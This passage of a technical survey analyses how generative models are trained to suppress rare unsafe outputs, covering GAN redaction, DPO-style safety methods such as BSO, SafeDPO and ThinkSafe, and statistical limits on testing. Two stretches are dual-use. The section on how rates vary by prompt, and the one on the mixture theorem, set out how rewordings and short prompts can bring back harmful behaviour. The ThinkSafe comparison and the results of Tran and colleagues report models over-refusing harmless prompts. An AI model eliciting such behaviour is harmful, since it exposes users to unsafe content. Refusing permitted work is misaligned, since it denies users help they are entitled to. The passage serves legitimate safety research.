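A developer may have a test for unsafe images but no good collection of them. For this case, Kong and Chaudhuri gather examples from the generator as training proceeds:

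1. Start with any training images that fail the test.
2. Draw T images from the current generator and test them.
3. Add the failures to the collection and train against it.
4. Repeat with the updated generator.

This method concentrates on the bad images that the generator is most likely to produce. RePULSe has the same aim for language models but uses a second model to search for bad outputs, whereas this method can only find those that appear in the generator's own samples. The longest standard run, on a third set of photographs, drew 1,000 images in each of 40 rounds. If one in a million images were unsafe, that run would have had about a 4% chance of finding even one.

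An appendix proves that the unsafe rate converges to zero in a simplified model of this process. The model assumes that every round multiplies the rate of each kind of failure by a factor below 1. This factor is assumed to depend on T and the mix of easy and hard failures, but not on how rare failures have become. That assumption is least plausible for rare outputs, because a round that finds no failures adds nothing to the collection.

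#### How far the rates fell

In the main experiments, each model had to stop producing one class. This was the digit zero for MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and aeroplanes for the two sets of photographs. A third version of the method passes a safety classifier's scores directly into the discriminator.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted images before | 11% | 13% | 6.2% |
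| After, with ready-made examples | 0.0080% | 0.75% | 0.088% |
| After, with examples collected in rounds | 0.0064% | 0.76% | 0.077% |
| After, with a classifier | 0.0052% | 1.16% | 0.116% |
| Image quality before | Inception score 7.82 | FID 36.2 | FID 79.1 |
| Image quality after | 7.16 to 7.20 | 33.2 to 34.8 | 77.0 to 77.8 |

(The quality scores before and after are not directly comparable, because the comparison set no longer includes the removed class.)

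On MNIST the unwanted class became about 2,000 times rarer, but on CIFAR-10 it became at most 17 times rarer. The remaining aeroplanes on CIFAR-10 were still about 7,500 times as common as a one-in-a-million failure. Stronger suppression also tended to reduce image quality. With the classifier version on CIFAR-10, aeroplanes made up 1.3% of outputs and the FID was 33.7 when unsafe examples were 20% of the fakes, compared with 4.3% and 26.9 when they were 5%.

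In a single MNIST run with examples collected in rounds, removing label smoothing raised the rate of unwanted outputs from 0.008% to 0.37% and lowered the Inception score from 7.17 to 4.81, even though the ideal generator in the theorem is the same with or without smoothing.

In some experiments, the faults were much rarer to begin with. In one, the unwanted outputs were CIFAR-10 images that a classifier couldn't assign clearly to any class. Their rate fell from 17.2% to 14.9% under the loosest definition of ambiguity, from 2.28% to 1.67% under a stricter one, and from 0.058% to 0.022% under the strictest. The FID improved from 36.2 to about 27 under each definition, and here the scores are comparable because the training data contained no such images.

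The rarest group shrank by the largest factor, so suppression wasn't obviously harder for rarer outputs at these rates. But 0.058% is still nearly six in 10,000, and the measurement was based on about 29 ambiguous images before redaction and 11 afterwards.

Kong and Chaudhuri measured each rate from 50,000 generated images. One MNIST run produced no images of the digit zero, but at 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about six in 100,000, which is 60 times the one-in-a-million rate in this report's standing example. The methods also cover only unconditional generators, which take no prompt.

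### How many safety labels a guarantee needs

*Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) studied the general problem behind these methods. A learner receives examples of safe data and can query an oracle to check whether any other output is safe. It must produce a model that has an unsafe rate of at most u and fits the data almost as well as the best completely safe model in some family.

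If the learner must choose a model from that family, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of features that describe an output. This can happen for uniform distributions over boxes, even when the tolerated unsafe rate is a quarter.

In a simpler example of theirs, each model in a family outputs 0 half the time and its own number i the other half. The data are always 0. Only one other number is safe, and the learner doesn't know which. To choose a safe model from the family, the learner has to find that number, but the data give no information about it. A learner that can choose a model outside the family can use one that always outputs 0, which is safe and fits the data perfectly.

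Hanneke and colleagues prove that this freedom always makes the number of questions polynomial. Their algorithm, which Kong and Chaudhuri simplified for GANs, repeatedly fits the best model that avoids every known unsafe output, samples from it and asks about the samples. If some of the samples are unsafe in every round, it picks one of the fitted models at random and keeps an output only if a model from a later round could also produce it. Otherwise it returns a fixed safe output. The number of questions is of order

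ln N/(g² · u)

where N is the number of models in the family and g is the tolerated loss of fit, as a fraction of the largest possible loss. With ln N = 100 and g = 0.1, an unsafe rate of one in a million would take about ten billion questions, ignoring constant factors.

In *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) reduce the number of outputs that must be checked for safety by assuming that the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs is fairly simple. They measure simplicity by the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of outputs that the permitted classifiers can label in every possible way. For classifiers that separate outputs with a flat boundary in a space of 99 features, d is 100.

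Their method fits a model to the data, labels samples from it, trains a classifier on the labels and then restricts the model to outputs the classifier accepts. If well-fitting models are safe at least some constant fraction of the time, the number of labels is of order

(d/u) · ln(1/u)

With d = 100, a tolerated rate u of one in a million requires about 1.4 billion labels, and one in a billion requires about two trillion. Choosing which outputs to label could greatly reduce the number of labels, because in favourable cases it would grow with ln(1/u) instead of 1/u. Rittler and Chaudhuri say that proving a case favourable is challenging.

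Checking a finished model takes less work. If about three million labelled samples are all safe, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the unsafe rate is below one in a million.

If the data are entirely safe and the family contains their true distribution, maximum-likelihood training needs no safety labels. It needs on the order of ln N/u training examples, which is 100 million when ln N = 100 and the tolerated rate u is one in a million. No learner that must choose from the family can avoid the dependence on u. With fewer than 1/(8u) examples, or 125,000 at the same rate, there are problems on which any such learner exceeds the tolerated rate at least a quarter of the time.

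### The discriminator's blind spot

That lower limit exists because a model can be unsafe at rate u and still differ from the data by only about u. Suppose a generator matches safe data perfectly except that a share ε of its outputs are unsafe. A judge sees one output, which is equally likely to be real or generated, and guesses which it is. The best judge calls every unsafe output generated and guesses on the rest, so it is right with probability

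1/2 + ε/2

At one in a million, this is 50.00005%.

The same limit applies to an imperfect generator. Define a discriminator's power as the probability that it calls a real output real minus the probability that it calls a generated one real. Power is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. If no discriminator can tell the generator's safe outputs from the data with power above δ, adding unsafe outputs at rate ε raises the maximum power to at most δ + ε. Slightly wrong textures that give a power of 0.1 would affect the discriminator's training 100,000 times as much as unsafe outputs that occur once in a million samples.

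An ideal discriminator gives even a rare unsafe output a score of zero, but a trained one may not, because learning to do so would hardly improve its training score. To prepare their ImageNet model for rejection sampling, Azadi and colleagues trained an extra layer of the discriminator on 10,000 generated images. A failure that occurs once in a million images would have had a 1% chance of appearing among them. If it didn't appear, its acceptance probability would depend on which other images it resembled.

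Training on unsafe examples keeps harms that somebody has listed from being missed, because the developer can make those examples as common as necessary, but it doesn't make unlisted harms any easier to notice.

### Is indistinguishable imitation safe?

People in online discussions of AI safety sometimes argue that a system is safe if no discriminator can tell its behaviour from a trusted person's. If so, a good enough adversarial game would ensure safety without anyone having to define what counts as harm.

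Part of this is correct. Let h be the person's distribution and q the system's. If no test has a power above δ, then for every set of unsafe outputs U,

q(U) ≤ h(U) + δ

because checking whether an output is in U is itself a test. Like a cap on the density ratio, this covers harms that nobody has listed.

Because δ is added to the person's unsafe rate, the system could produce unsafe outputs even if the person never does. Suppose the best discriminator is right 50.5% of the time, which most people would call indistinguishable. Its power is 0.01, so even if the person's unsafe rate is zero, the system could be unsafe once in 100 outputs, or 310 million times in 31 billion weekly replies. A cap would multiply the person's rate instead, so the system could never do anything the person never did.

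The best discriminator's accuracy would have to be at most 50.00005% to guarantee an unsafe output rate of one in a million. Measuring accuracy that finely takes about a trillion trials, because the sampling error in n trials is roughly 0.5/√n. Testing outputs directly takes about three million trials, if somebody can recognise the unsafe ones. The accuracy trials measure only the discriminator the developer managed to train. A harm too subtle for it to detect, such as a well-hidden flaw in computer code, could be far more common than its accuracy implies.

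A defender of the argument could require that the system be indistinguishable from the trusted person over everything it will ever produce, not just one output at a time. A one-in-a-million failure is almost certain to appear among a billion outputs, where a judge could detect it. A system that passed this test would be about as unlikely as the trusted person to produce any unsafe output among those billion. But before release, the developer would have to collect and compare many sets of a billion outputs from both the system and the person, and no person can write a billion replies.

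## What carries over from GANs to language model fine-tuning

Under the redaction theorem for GANs, an ideal generator ends up producing exactly the safe part of its training data. The theorem does not apply directly to language models, because they take prompts, produce tokens instead of pixels, and use a softmax, which can't give an unsafe reply a probability of exactly zero. Unlike a GAN, however, a language model can compute the probability of any output, and several fine-tuning methods use this to estimate density ratios without a separate discriminator.

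### Moving outputs and reweighting them

Training a GAN changes the function that turns random numbers into images. Suppose a simple generator takes a uniformly random number between 0 and 1 and outputs it unchanged, and outputs above 0.999999 are unsafe, so the base rate of unsafe outputs is one in a million. If training makes the function multiply its input by 0.999999, the unsafe outputs disappear and the result is exactly the original distribution conditioned on safety.

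If the function instead subtracts a millionth from its input, the unsafe outputs also disappear, but the generator can now produce numbers slightly below zero, which it never did before. This makes KL(q‖p) infinite, and no cap on the density ratio holds, even though no output has moved by more than a millionth. A retrained GAN may not be a reweighting of the original, so the earlier results on caps and KL budgets apply to GANs with rejection sampling but may not apply to redacted GANs.

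Fine-tuning a softmax language model changes the probabilities of strings but not which strings are possible. However, a developer who is worried about one particular dangerous reply can compute its probability before and after fine-tuning, even if it is 10⁻³⁰, by running each model once over the text. Developers still have to estimate the total probability of all unsafe replies by sampling.

### Which assumptions survive

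GAN training relies on gradients that pass through the generator's output. A discriminator's score varies smoothly with an image's pixels, so the gradient shows how each pixel should change. Tokens are discrete, so when a language model is trained against a discriminator, the score is usually used as a reward. The reward indicates whether to make a sampled text more or less likely, but not how to repair it.

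The optimal discriminator is less important for language models because we can compute the ratio q(y)/p(y) between the fine-tuned and base versions exactly. Training still has to estimate how the model differs from what the developer wants, because the developer's goal is available only as examples or human judgements.

The language model theorems also assume unlimited capacity, which is no more realistic for language models than for GANs. They also require knowing which outputs are unsafe, using safety labels or a classifier instead of image classes such as aeroplanes. Harm is harder to label than aeroplanes, so this assumption is probably less likely to hold for text.

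Fine-tuning can use fresh samples from the current model, as reinforcement learning does, or a fixed dataset, as many methods that need less compute do. This choice matters a great deal for unsafe outputs that nobody has listed.

The assumption that most clearly fails for language models is that there is no prompt. A language model has a separate output distribution for each prompt, so a guarantee about one distribution must hold separately for every prompt, including those missing from the training data.

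### A language model as its own discriminator

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model*, gave an early example of a GAN-like method without a second network. Their method, generalised self-imitation learning, trains on good replies without needing bad ones for comparison. Let q₀ be a frozen copy of the model and q the version in training. In its simplest form, the method defines

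D(y) = q(y)/(q(y) + q₀(y))

and trains D as a GAN discriminator, to tell the good replies from samples of q₀. By the formula for the best GAN discriminator, training is complete when q equals p_data, the distribution of good replies. If a reply is three times as common in the data as in the samples, q has to make it three times as likely as before. The developer can then draw new samples from q and repeat the process.

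If the good replies include nothing unsafe, the ideal q never produces anything unsafe, as with an ideal GAN. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements for data coverage and model capacity are "rarely met".

The method's safety test used a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on the preferred replies from a dataset of 170,000 dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 preferred the model's replies to those in the dataset about 60% of the time. GPT-4 was comparing overall quality, so this result doesn't measure how often the model's replies are unsafe. The method also relies on samples to find the model's flaws, so it will usually miss one-in-a-million failures.

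### BSO: matching ratios from labelled pairs

Safety datasets often contain pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a label for the more helpful one. DPO, which trains on such pairs, assumes that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The exponential tilt implies that the reward r(y) equals β ln(q(y)/p(y)) plus a constant, which cancels in the difference. DPO can therefore train q directly by minimising −ln σ(m), where

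m = β ln(q(y₁)/p(y₁)) − β ln(q(y₂)/p(y₂))

and y₁ is the preferred reply.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, add safety to this scheme and treat the whole problem as density-ratio matching. BSO stands for Bregman Safety Optimization. Its target is the exponential tilt with a penalty λ on every unsafe output. Let s be 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a safe one, and let P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities that people find y₁ or y₂ more helpful. Then

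q(y₁)/q(y₂) = p(y₁)/p(y₂) · (P₁/P₂)^(1/β) · exp(−λ(s₁ − s₂)/β)

Suppose y₁ is unsafe, y₂ is safe, and people find y₁ more helpful 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. With β = 0.1, optimizing for helpfulness alone would multiply the odds of y₁ over y₂ by 22,000. Subtracting a penalty of 2 from y₁'s reward would instead divide those odds by 22,000.

To train towards this target, BSO compares two numbers for each pair:

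R_data = P₂/P₁ and R = exp(−m − λ(s₁ − s₂))

They are equal for every pair if q is the target. The method measures their difference with a Bregman divergence, which uses a strictly convex function h:

h(R_data) − h(R) − h′(R)(R_data − R)

This is the height of the curve h above its tangent line, and it is zero only when the two numbers are equal. With h(x) = x² it is the squared difference. Nobody knows R_data for a given pair, but Nguyen and colleagues show that averaging over the preference labels removes it. The loss then needs only R:

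h′(R) · R − h(R) − h′(1/R)

Each choice of h gives a different training method with the same ideal solution. One choice gives ln(1 + R), the loss used by an earlier method called SafeDPO. This loss reduces to the ordinary DPO loss when λ = 0.

Under the optimality theorem, a model with sufficient capacity reaches the target exactly when it minimises the divergence. The proof also requires the data to have full support, meaning that any pair of possible replies could appear in it. The theorem concerns averages over the true preference probabilities, whereas the experiments used about 27,000 training pairs.

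#### SafeDPO's hard constraint

In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) set a stricter goal, that the model never produce an unsafe reply. They give unsafe replies a reward of minus infinity, so the ideal q is the exponential tilt with an infinite penalty. They assume that the base model gives safe replies at least some fixed probability δ on every prompt, since otherwise the model might have no safe reply to produce.

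An infinite penalty needs no infinite numbers in training, because it only changes which reply should win. SafeDPO edits the dataset:

1. If the more helpful reply is safe, keep the pair.
2. If the more helpful reply is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
3. If both are unsafe, drop the pair.

Kim and colleagues prove that DPO on the edited data has the same objective as DPO with the infinite penalty. They also add a margin to the loss for pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply, and prove that it leaves the ideal solution unchanged. The loss for such a pair keeps falling as the gap m grows, so no finite gap is optimal. The margin only delays when the gradient shrinks. With β = 0.1 and a margin of 10, this happens once the unsafe reply has become about 10⁴³ times less likely relative to the safe one.

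BSO's practical version makes the same edits to the data, because a large λ in the loss is numerically unstable. After the swap, the safe reply is preferred in every mixed pair, so R_data is zero and the ideal solution gives unsafe replies no probability at any λ. The penalty λ therefore no longer sets the target, as it did in the theorem, and only affects how strongly training moves the model toward it.

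#### Benchmark results and the best penalty

Nguyen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a public set of labelled pairs. They generated one reply for each of about 3,000 test entries and scored it with separate models of helpfulness and cost. BSO did better than Safe RLHF, SafeDPO and the stepwise method of Wachi and colleagues on both measures, by a larger margin on Qwen. A language model judge also ranked it first on both measures for Llama.

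Nguyen and colleagues then varied the penalty from 5 to 50 on the Qwen model. At low penalties, replies stayed helpful but became only slightly safer. The best setting was 30, which gave slightly more harmless replies than SafeDPO, and harmlessness fell from 40 upwards. They read this as support for their theory, but a heavier penalty should never make the ideal solution less safe. With equal rewards and any β up to 1, even a penalty of 5 should cut the odds of an unsafe reply at least 148-fold. The results therefore reflect the training process more than the target.

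The weights in the loss suggest one reason. BSO's preferred h gives a pair a weight of

(R^1.2 + R^(−0.2))/4

which is one half at the start of training if both replies have the same safety label. For a safe reply paired with an unsafe one, R starts at e³⁰ when the penalty is 30, and the weight is about 10¹⁵. The published settings limit the size of each gradient, and that limit presumably decides how large these updates really are.

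### Unsafe outputs missing from the pairs

Suppose a prompt again allows outputs A, B and C with base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only C is unsafe, but every training pair compares A with B, and people like both equally. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio q(A)/q(B), and it is lowest when A is twice as likely as B. The base model has this ratio, but so does a model that produces C 90% of the time, A 6.7% and B 3.3%. The pairs contain no direct information about C, which is why the BSO proof needs full support.

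Training starts from the base model, so nothing in particular should push C to 90%. But pairwise losses reward only a wider gap between the preferred and rejected replies, and both can become less likely as the gap grows. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, found that the probability of preferred replies fell markedly when they trained Gemma 2 with DPO and with SafeDPO. Xiao and colleagues saw the same in another pairwise method and warned that the lost probability may go to replies outside the data. Some of those replies could be unsafe, and the loss would not measure this shift.

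A GAN would detect a large shift of this kind. If C made up 90% of the generator's output, it would fill most of the next batch, and the discriminator would learn to reject it because the real data don't contain it. Reinforcement learning would detect it too, if the reward model recognised C. If C occurs once in a million outputs, neither method is likely to sample it, so the advantage of fresh samples is that a rare failure can't become common unnoticed. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) similarly argues that good results on a fixed dataset don't guarantee that a policy learned from recorded behaviour will be safe in the situations it creates.

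Fixed data have an advantage over fresh samples for unsafe outputs that appear in the pairs. Cherednichenko and Klypa criticise DPO because it gives improbable pairs the same weight as probable ones. This equal weighting is useful for suppression because the weight depends on how far q has moved from p, not on how rare the reply was. A reply in the pairs with a probability of one in a billion gets as strong a push as one the model produces half the time.

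However, somebody must first find the unsafe reply. Dataset builders usually search for harmful examples deliberately, so their datasets cover known harms much better than random samples would, but this doesn't help with kinds of failure that nobody thought to look for.

### ThinkSafe: training on a model's own safe answers

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) explicitly target the safe-conditioned distribution. Their method, ThinkSafe, is meant for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering and can lose some of their safety training when developers improve that reasoning. A frozen copy of the model answers harmless and harmful prompts, a safety classifier discards the answers it classifies as unsafe, and the model then trains on the rest. The method doesn't use a larger teacher model because the teacher's safe answers would generally be further from the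 base model in KL divergence than the safe-conditioned distribution is.

On harmful prompts, few of the model's own answers may pass. ThinkSafe therefore adds an instruction before the prompt saying that the request is harmful and the model should refuse. More answers then pass, but their proportions change. Suppose half of the safe answers to a prompt are refusals and half are careful, useful replies, and the instruction makes refusals ten times as likely without changing the likelihood of the useful replies. Refusals then make up 91% of the safe answers, and the KL divergence from the intended mixture is 0.39 nats. Lee and colleagues prove that this divergence is at most the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is 0.51 nats here.

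The table compares ThinkSafe with DirectRefusal, which trains on refusals without any reasoning.

| | Qwen3 0.6B before | Direct-Refusal | ThinkSafe | Qwen3 1.7B before | Direct-Refusal | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, HarmBench | 68.4% | 43.9% | 40.4% | 52.7% | 38.5% | 28.7% |
| Harmful replies, StrongReject | 66.5% | 11.8% | 33.9% | 36.1% | 5.8% | 9.6% |
| Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | 52.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 51.1% | 35.8% | 29.2% |
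| Refusals of harmless prompts | 5.2% | 83.6% | 6.4% | 1.2% | 61.6% | 2.0% |
| Average reasoning score | 45.0% | 40.6% | 44.0% | 64.9% | 64.0% | 64.4% |

ThinkSafe made the models much safer while keeping almost all of their reasoning ability and causing few unnecessary refusals. It also made the smaller model safer than GRPO did, in about a seventh of the time. GRPO uses fresh samples, but when failures are this common, a single batch of samples from a frozen model evidently contains enough of them.

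If failures occur once in a million samples, the filter usually has nothing to remove. The filtered set is then the same as the unfiltered set, so training on it can't distinguish the safe-conditioned distribution from the base model. Even with unlimited samples, the signal is weak. In the earlier one-parameter model, training on safe answers amounts to minimising −ln(1 − u), where u is the unsafe rate, and this is the same slow loss as in unlikelihood training. Any real suppression of a rare failure would have to come from the refusals the model learns on harmful prompts, if those refusals generalise to the rare failure.

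### Weaker KL penalties and longer training

If the ideal solution is safe and the trained model is not, a developer might weaken the KL penalty or train for longer. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (Tran, Wachi and colleagues, 2025) tests both on a 7-billion-parameter model, trained first for helpfulness with DPO and then for safety with a range of KL weights and training lengths. Weaker penalties made the model considerably safer. Longer training also helped, but the gains often levelled off. Neither change necessarily improved the trade-off between safety and helpfulness, because the safer models were often less helpful, and those trained with the most extreme settings sometimes produced garbled text.

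Better data gave a similar result. Tran and colleagues removed the 577 of 26,872 training pairs in which a safety classifier rated the supposedly safer reply as clearly less safe. The model became significantly safer at the same settings, but the trade-off was generally the same.

With a perfect yes/no penalty, a stronger tilt should not make a model less helpful on harmless prompts, because it preserves the relative proportions of all safe replies. The safety labels in this experiment ranked replies instead of dividing them into safe and unsafe, so some of the lost helpfulness may come from the target, which can favour a refusal over a useful safe answer. Some also seems to come from overgeneralisation. After safety training, tokens that begin a refusal had much higher scores even when the prompt was a string of random tokens. Tran and colleagues measured this bias on 500 random examples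 and subtracted it from the scores of the first 20 tokens of each reply. In one model, this raised the win rate against the original model from 0.59 to 0.67 while safety stayed high.

The training pairs contain no information about random prompts, yet training on the pairs still changed how the model responded to them. Training on known harms can therefore affect unlisted ones, though a general habit of refusing is an imprecise way to do it. But several existing models that scored well on safety overall were still weak on adult content, even though the training data had about as many examples of it as of other categories.

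Other studies found similar problems with DPO-style training. Cherednichenko and Klypa compared methods on models from eight families. DPO and SafeDPO were among the best at resisting harmful requests, but they refused harmless prompts more often and gave poorer answers. Changing β also did not predictably control how far they moved from the base model. The comparison may favour the researchers' own method, Suan, because they tuned its settings but left the other methods at their published defaults. Suan penalises changes to the probability of both replies in a pair, which limits the loss of probability described above but does not directly limit changes to the probability of replies outside the data. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes weak results to severe overfitting and proposes balancing how strongly training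 acts on the two replies.

### Scores that can't detect one-in-a-million failures

Kim and colleagues summarize SafeDPO's results as near-perfect safety, about 100%, with conservativeness as the tradeoff. Even a model that scored exactly 100% on a test of this size could still fail a very large number of times in use.

| Safety score | Replies tested | Highest unsafe rate that a perfect score allows |
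|---|---|---|
| Harmless share on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K (BSO) | about 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Overall safety score (Tran and colleagues) | 4,488 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Safety score in one category (Tran and colleagues) | 68 | 1 in 23 |
| Win rate against preferred replies (Xiao and colleagues) | not a count of unsafe replies | any |

(The limits use 95% confidence and treat the test prompts as a random sample.)

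A model that gives one unsafe reply in 10,000 has a 74% chance of producing no unsafe replies on 3,000 prompts. For a model that gives one in a million, the chance is 99.7%, so the test can hardly distinguish the two.

Averages can also hide common failures. ThinkSafe's main safety score is the mean of three harmful-reply rates and the rate of refusing harmless prompts, so it can improve while one of the harmful-reply rates gets worse. The test by Tran and colleagues covered 66 categories with 68 prompts each, so a model could fail every prompt in one category and still score 98.5% overall.

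## Rates that vary by prompt, and how to measure them

An average unsafe rate of one in a million can come from a rate of one in a hundred on one prompt in 10,000 and zero on the rest. At 31 billion messages a week, that produces about 31,000 unsafe replies a week, the same total as if every prompt carried equal risk. But someone who sends one of the risky prompts 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply, compared with 0.01% if the risk were spread evenly.

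When failures are concentrated on a few prompts, an exponential tilt still lowers the average rate by about the same factor, because it multiplies the odds on each prompt separately. Best-of-two selection with a perfect scorer helps much less, because it squares the rate on each prompt. If the model fails 1% of the time on one prompt in 10,000, selection lowers the average rate from one in a million to one in 100 million, instead of the one in a trillion calculated earlier for a uniform rate. Reinforcement learning can correct a 1% failure fairly quickly, but only if its training prompts include the bad ones or others similar enough.

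### How much rates differ between prompts

Angell and colleagues sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five open chat models. For each request, they compared one reply, made by always choosing the most likely token, with 10,000 randomly sampled replies.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
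| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of replies sampled per request can change which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B when few replies were sampled, but to more requests when there were over 1,000 replies per request.

A language model judged the replies, and at this scale even rare mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests. Olmo appeared to fail on 17.9%, which suggests that the judge was more accurate than that. Even if all of these failures were false alarms, the judge would have wrongly flagged only about one in 50,000 of Olmo's replies.

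Rates also vary between wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues took 309 of the requests and had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each, with no attempt to defeat the safeguards. For one request, Phi-4's estimated rate rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be too high, so they checked the worst rewordings of 100 requests by drawing 100 replies to each. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

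### A model as a mixture of two components

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, explain such differences by treating a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved component p₋ and a well-behaved component p₊. For any text x,

p(x) = ε · p₋(x) + (1 − ε) · p₊(x)

In the simplest case, p₋ is always unsafe and p₊ never is, so the weight ε is also the unsafe rate before any prompt. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an unsafe reply after a prompt x are

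ε/(1 − ε) · p₋(x)/p₊(x)

The second factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the prompt is under the bad component than under the good one. A ratio of 10,000 turns a rate of one in a million into about one in a hundred.

If the prompts come from the mixture, the average of these rates is again ε. At most one prompt in 10,000 can then have a rate of 1% or more, as in the opening example. Real users don't draw their prompts from the model, so the average rate for their prompts can be higher or lower.

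A safety penalty subtracts λ/β from the log-odds of an unsafe output, and the prompt adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. With λ/β = 10, a prompt with a ratio of about 22,000 cancels the penalty. The ratio of a longer text is the product of its sentences' ratios, each conditioned on the text before it, so their logarithms add. At 5 nats per sentence, two sentences cancel this penalty.

Wolf and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose that text drawn from p₋ supplies, on average, more than κ nats of evidence per sentence in favour of p₋, however much text has come before. Suppose also that behaviour has a score from −1 to 1, and that the bad component's average score is at most some negative number γ after every prompt. Then for any tolerance δ above zero, some prompt of length

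(ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ) + ln 4)/κ

brings the whole model's average score below γ + δ. Length here means the number of sentences. With ε at one in a million, δ = 0.1 and κ = 5, the formula gives 3.5 sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4. Best-of-16 selection by the same behaviour score adds about half a sentence.

A system prompt that encourages good behaviour is evidence for the good component, p₊, and so are the model's own safe replies earlier in a conversation. Wolf and colleagues show that the guaranteed length grows roughly in proportion to the amount of such text. They also note that a limit on prompt length could, in theory, protect a model whose bad component is rare enough.

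### Objections to the mixture theorem

The mixture alone assumes very little, because anyone can split a distribution into a better-behaved component and a worse-behaved one. The strong assumption is that evidence keeps arriving at a constant rate. If the text so far consists of insults, even the better-behaved component may start to predict more insults, and each further insult is then weaker evidence that the text comes from the worse-behaved one.

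In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues consider the case where each sentence supplies less evidence as the prompt gets longer, and acknowledge that the required length can then grow differently. In experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that the effect of N examples in a prompt grew as a power of N rather than in direct proportion to N. The table shows how many sentences it would take to raise a base rate of one in a million to even odds if the first sentence supplied 5 nats of evidence in every case.

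| λ/β | Every sentence supplies 5 nats | Total evidence grows with the square root of length | Each sentence supplies half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 | never |
| 10 | 5 | 23 | never |
| 20 | 7 | 46 | never |

The total evidence in the last column never reaches 10 nats, so a low enough base rate is safe against prompts of any length, even without a penalty.

The theorem also assumes that the bad component stays bad after every prompt, but ideal safety training might make this false. As with compliant openings, an exponential tilt applies its penalty whatever text came before, so it changes the components as well as their weights. A finite penalty fails only if context can push the base model's unsafe rate extremely close to 100%, and no prompt can overcome an infinite penalty or a perfect filter.

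Nobody can observe the components directly, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. For the behaviour they call agreeableness, they used the chat version of Llama 2 13B as the good component and a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as the bad one. Across their experiments, they estimated ln(1/ε) at 18 to 30, which puts the weight of the bad component between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. They estimated κ at 5 to 20 nats per sentence. Their fitted curve predicted that the chat model would change its behaviour after about three sentences, which was close to what happened. They warn that these values are approximate. The behaviours they tested were attitudes such as disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, not instructions for causing serious harm.

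In the same experiments, κ was about five times larger for the chat model than for the pretrained model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish, so less text may bring it back. For example, if training lowered ε from one in a hundred to one in a million but raised κ from 1 to 5, the text needed for even odds would fall from 4.6 sentences to 2.8.

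#### Does safety training change more than the weights?

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety training changes only the weights on the pretrained distribution's components or the components too, in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They derived a formula for how the probability of a behaviour should rise with the number of examples in the prompt if the model updates by Bayes' rule. Fitting the formula to measured curves gives separate estimates of a behaviour's initial weight and of how well the model can perform it.

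They first trained small networks on sequences from five artificial sources, then fine-tuned them to favour one source. Ordinary fine-tuning on a modest amount of data mostly changed how much weight the networks gave each source, and larger networks needed more data before this weighting shifted. DPO also changed the networks' models of the sources themselves, including the favoured one, whose sequences became less probable. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning lowered the initial weight of unsafe behaviours, but enough examples in the prompt still brought them back.

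These results support the mixture view for ordinary instruction tuning but don't establish it. Across seven larger models, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.163, while three formulas with no Bayesian basis had errors of 0.160 to 0.168. The Bayesian formula did predict best on the artificial data when Arora and colleagues fitted it to only the first 5% of each curve. They conclude that real models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian updating but don't claim to prove that the models work that way.

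### What a clean test supports

Suppose a tester draws N independent outputs and finds none unsafe. At a true rate of ε, the probability of this result is

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≈ exp(−εN)

which falls to 5% when εN = ln 20, or about 3. At 95% confidence, the tester can therefore conclude only that

ε < 3/N

The earlier figure of three million clean outputs for a bound of one in a million comes from this rule. A clean sample of 10,000 supports a bound of only three in 10,000. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that when the rate is well below 1/N, the average of N samples is almost always zero, so it can't be used to tell a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

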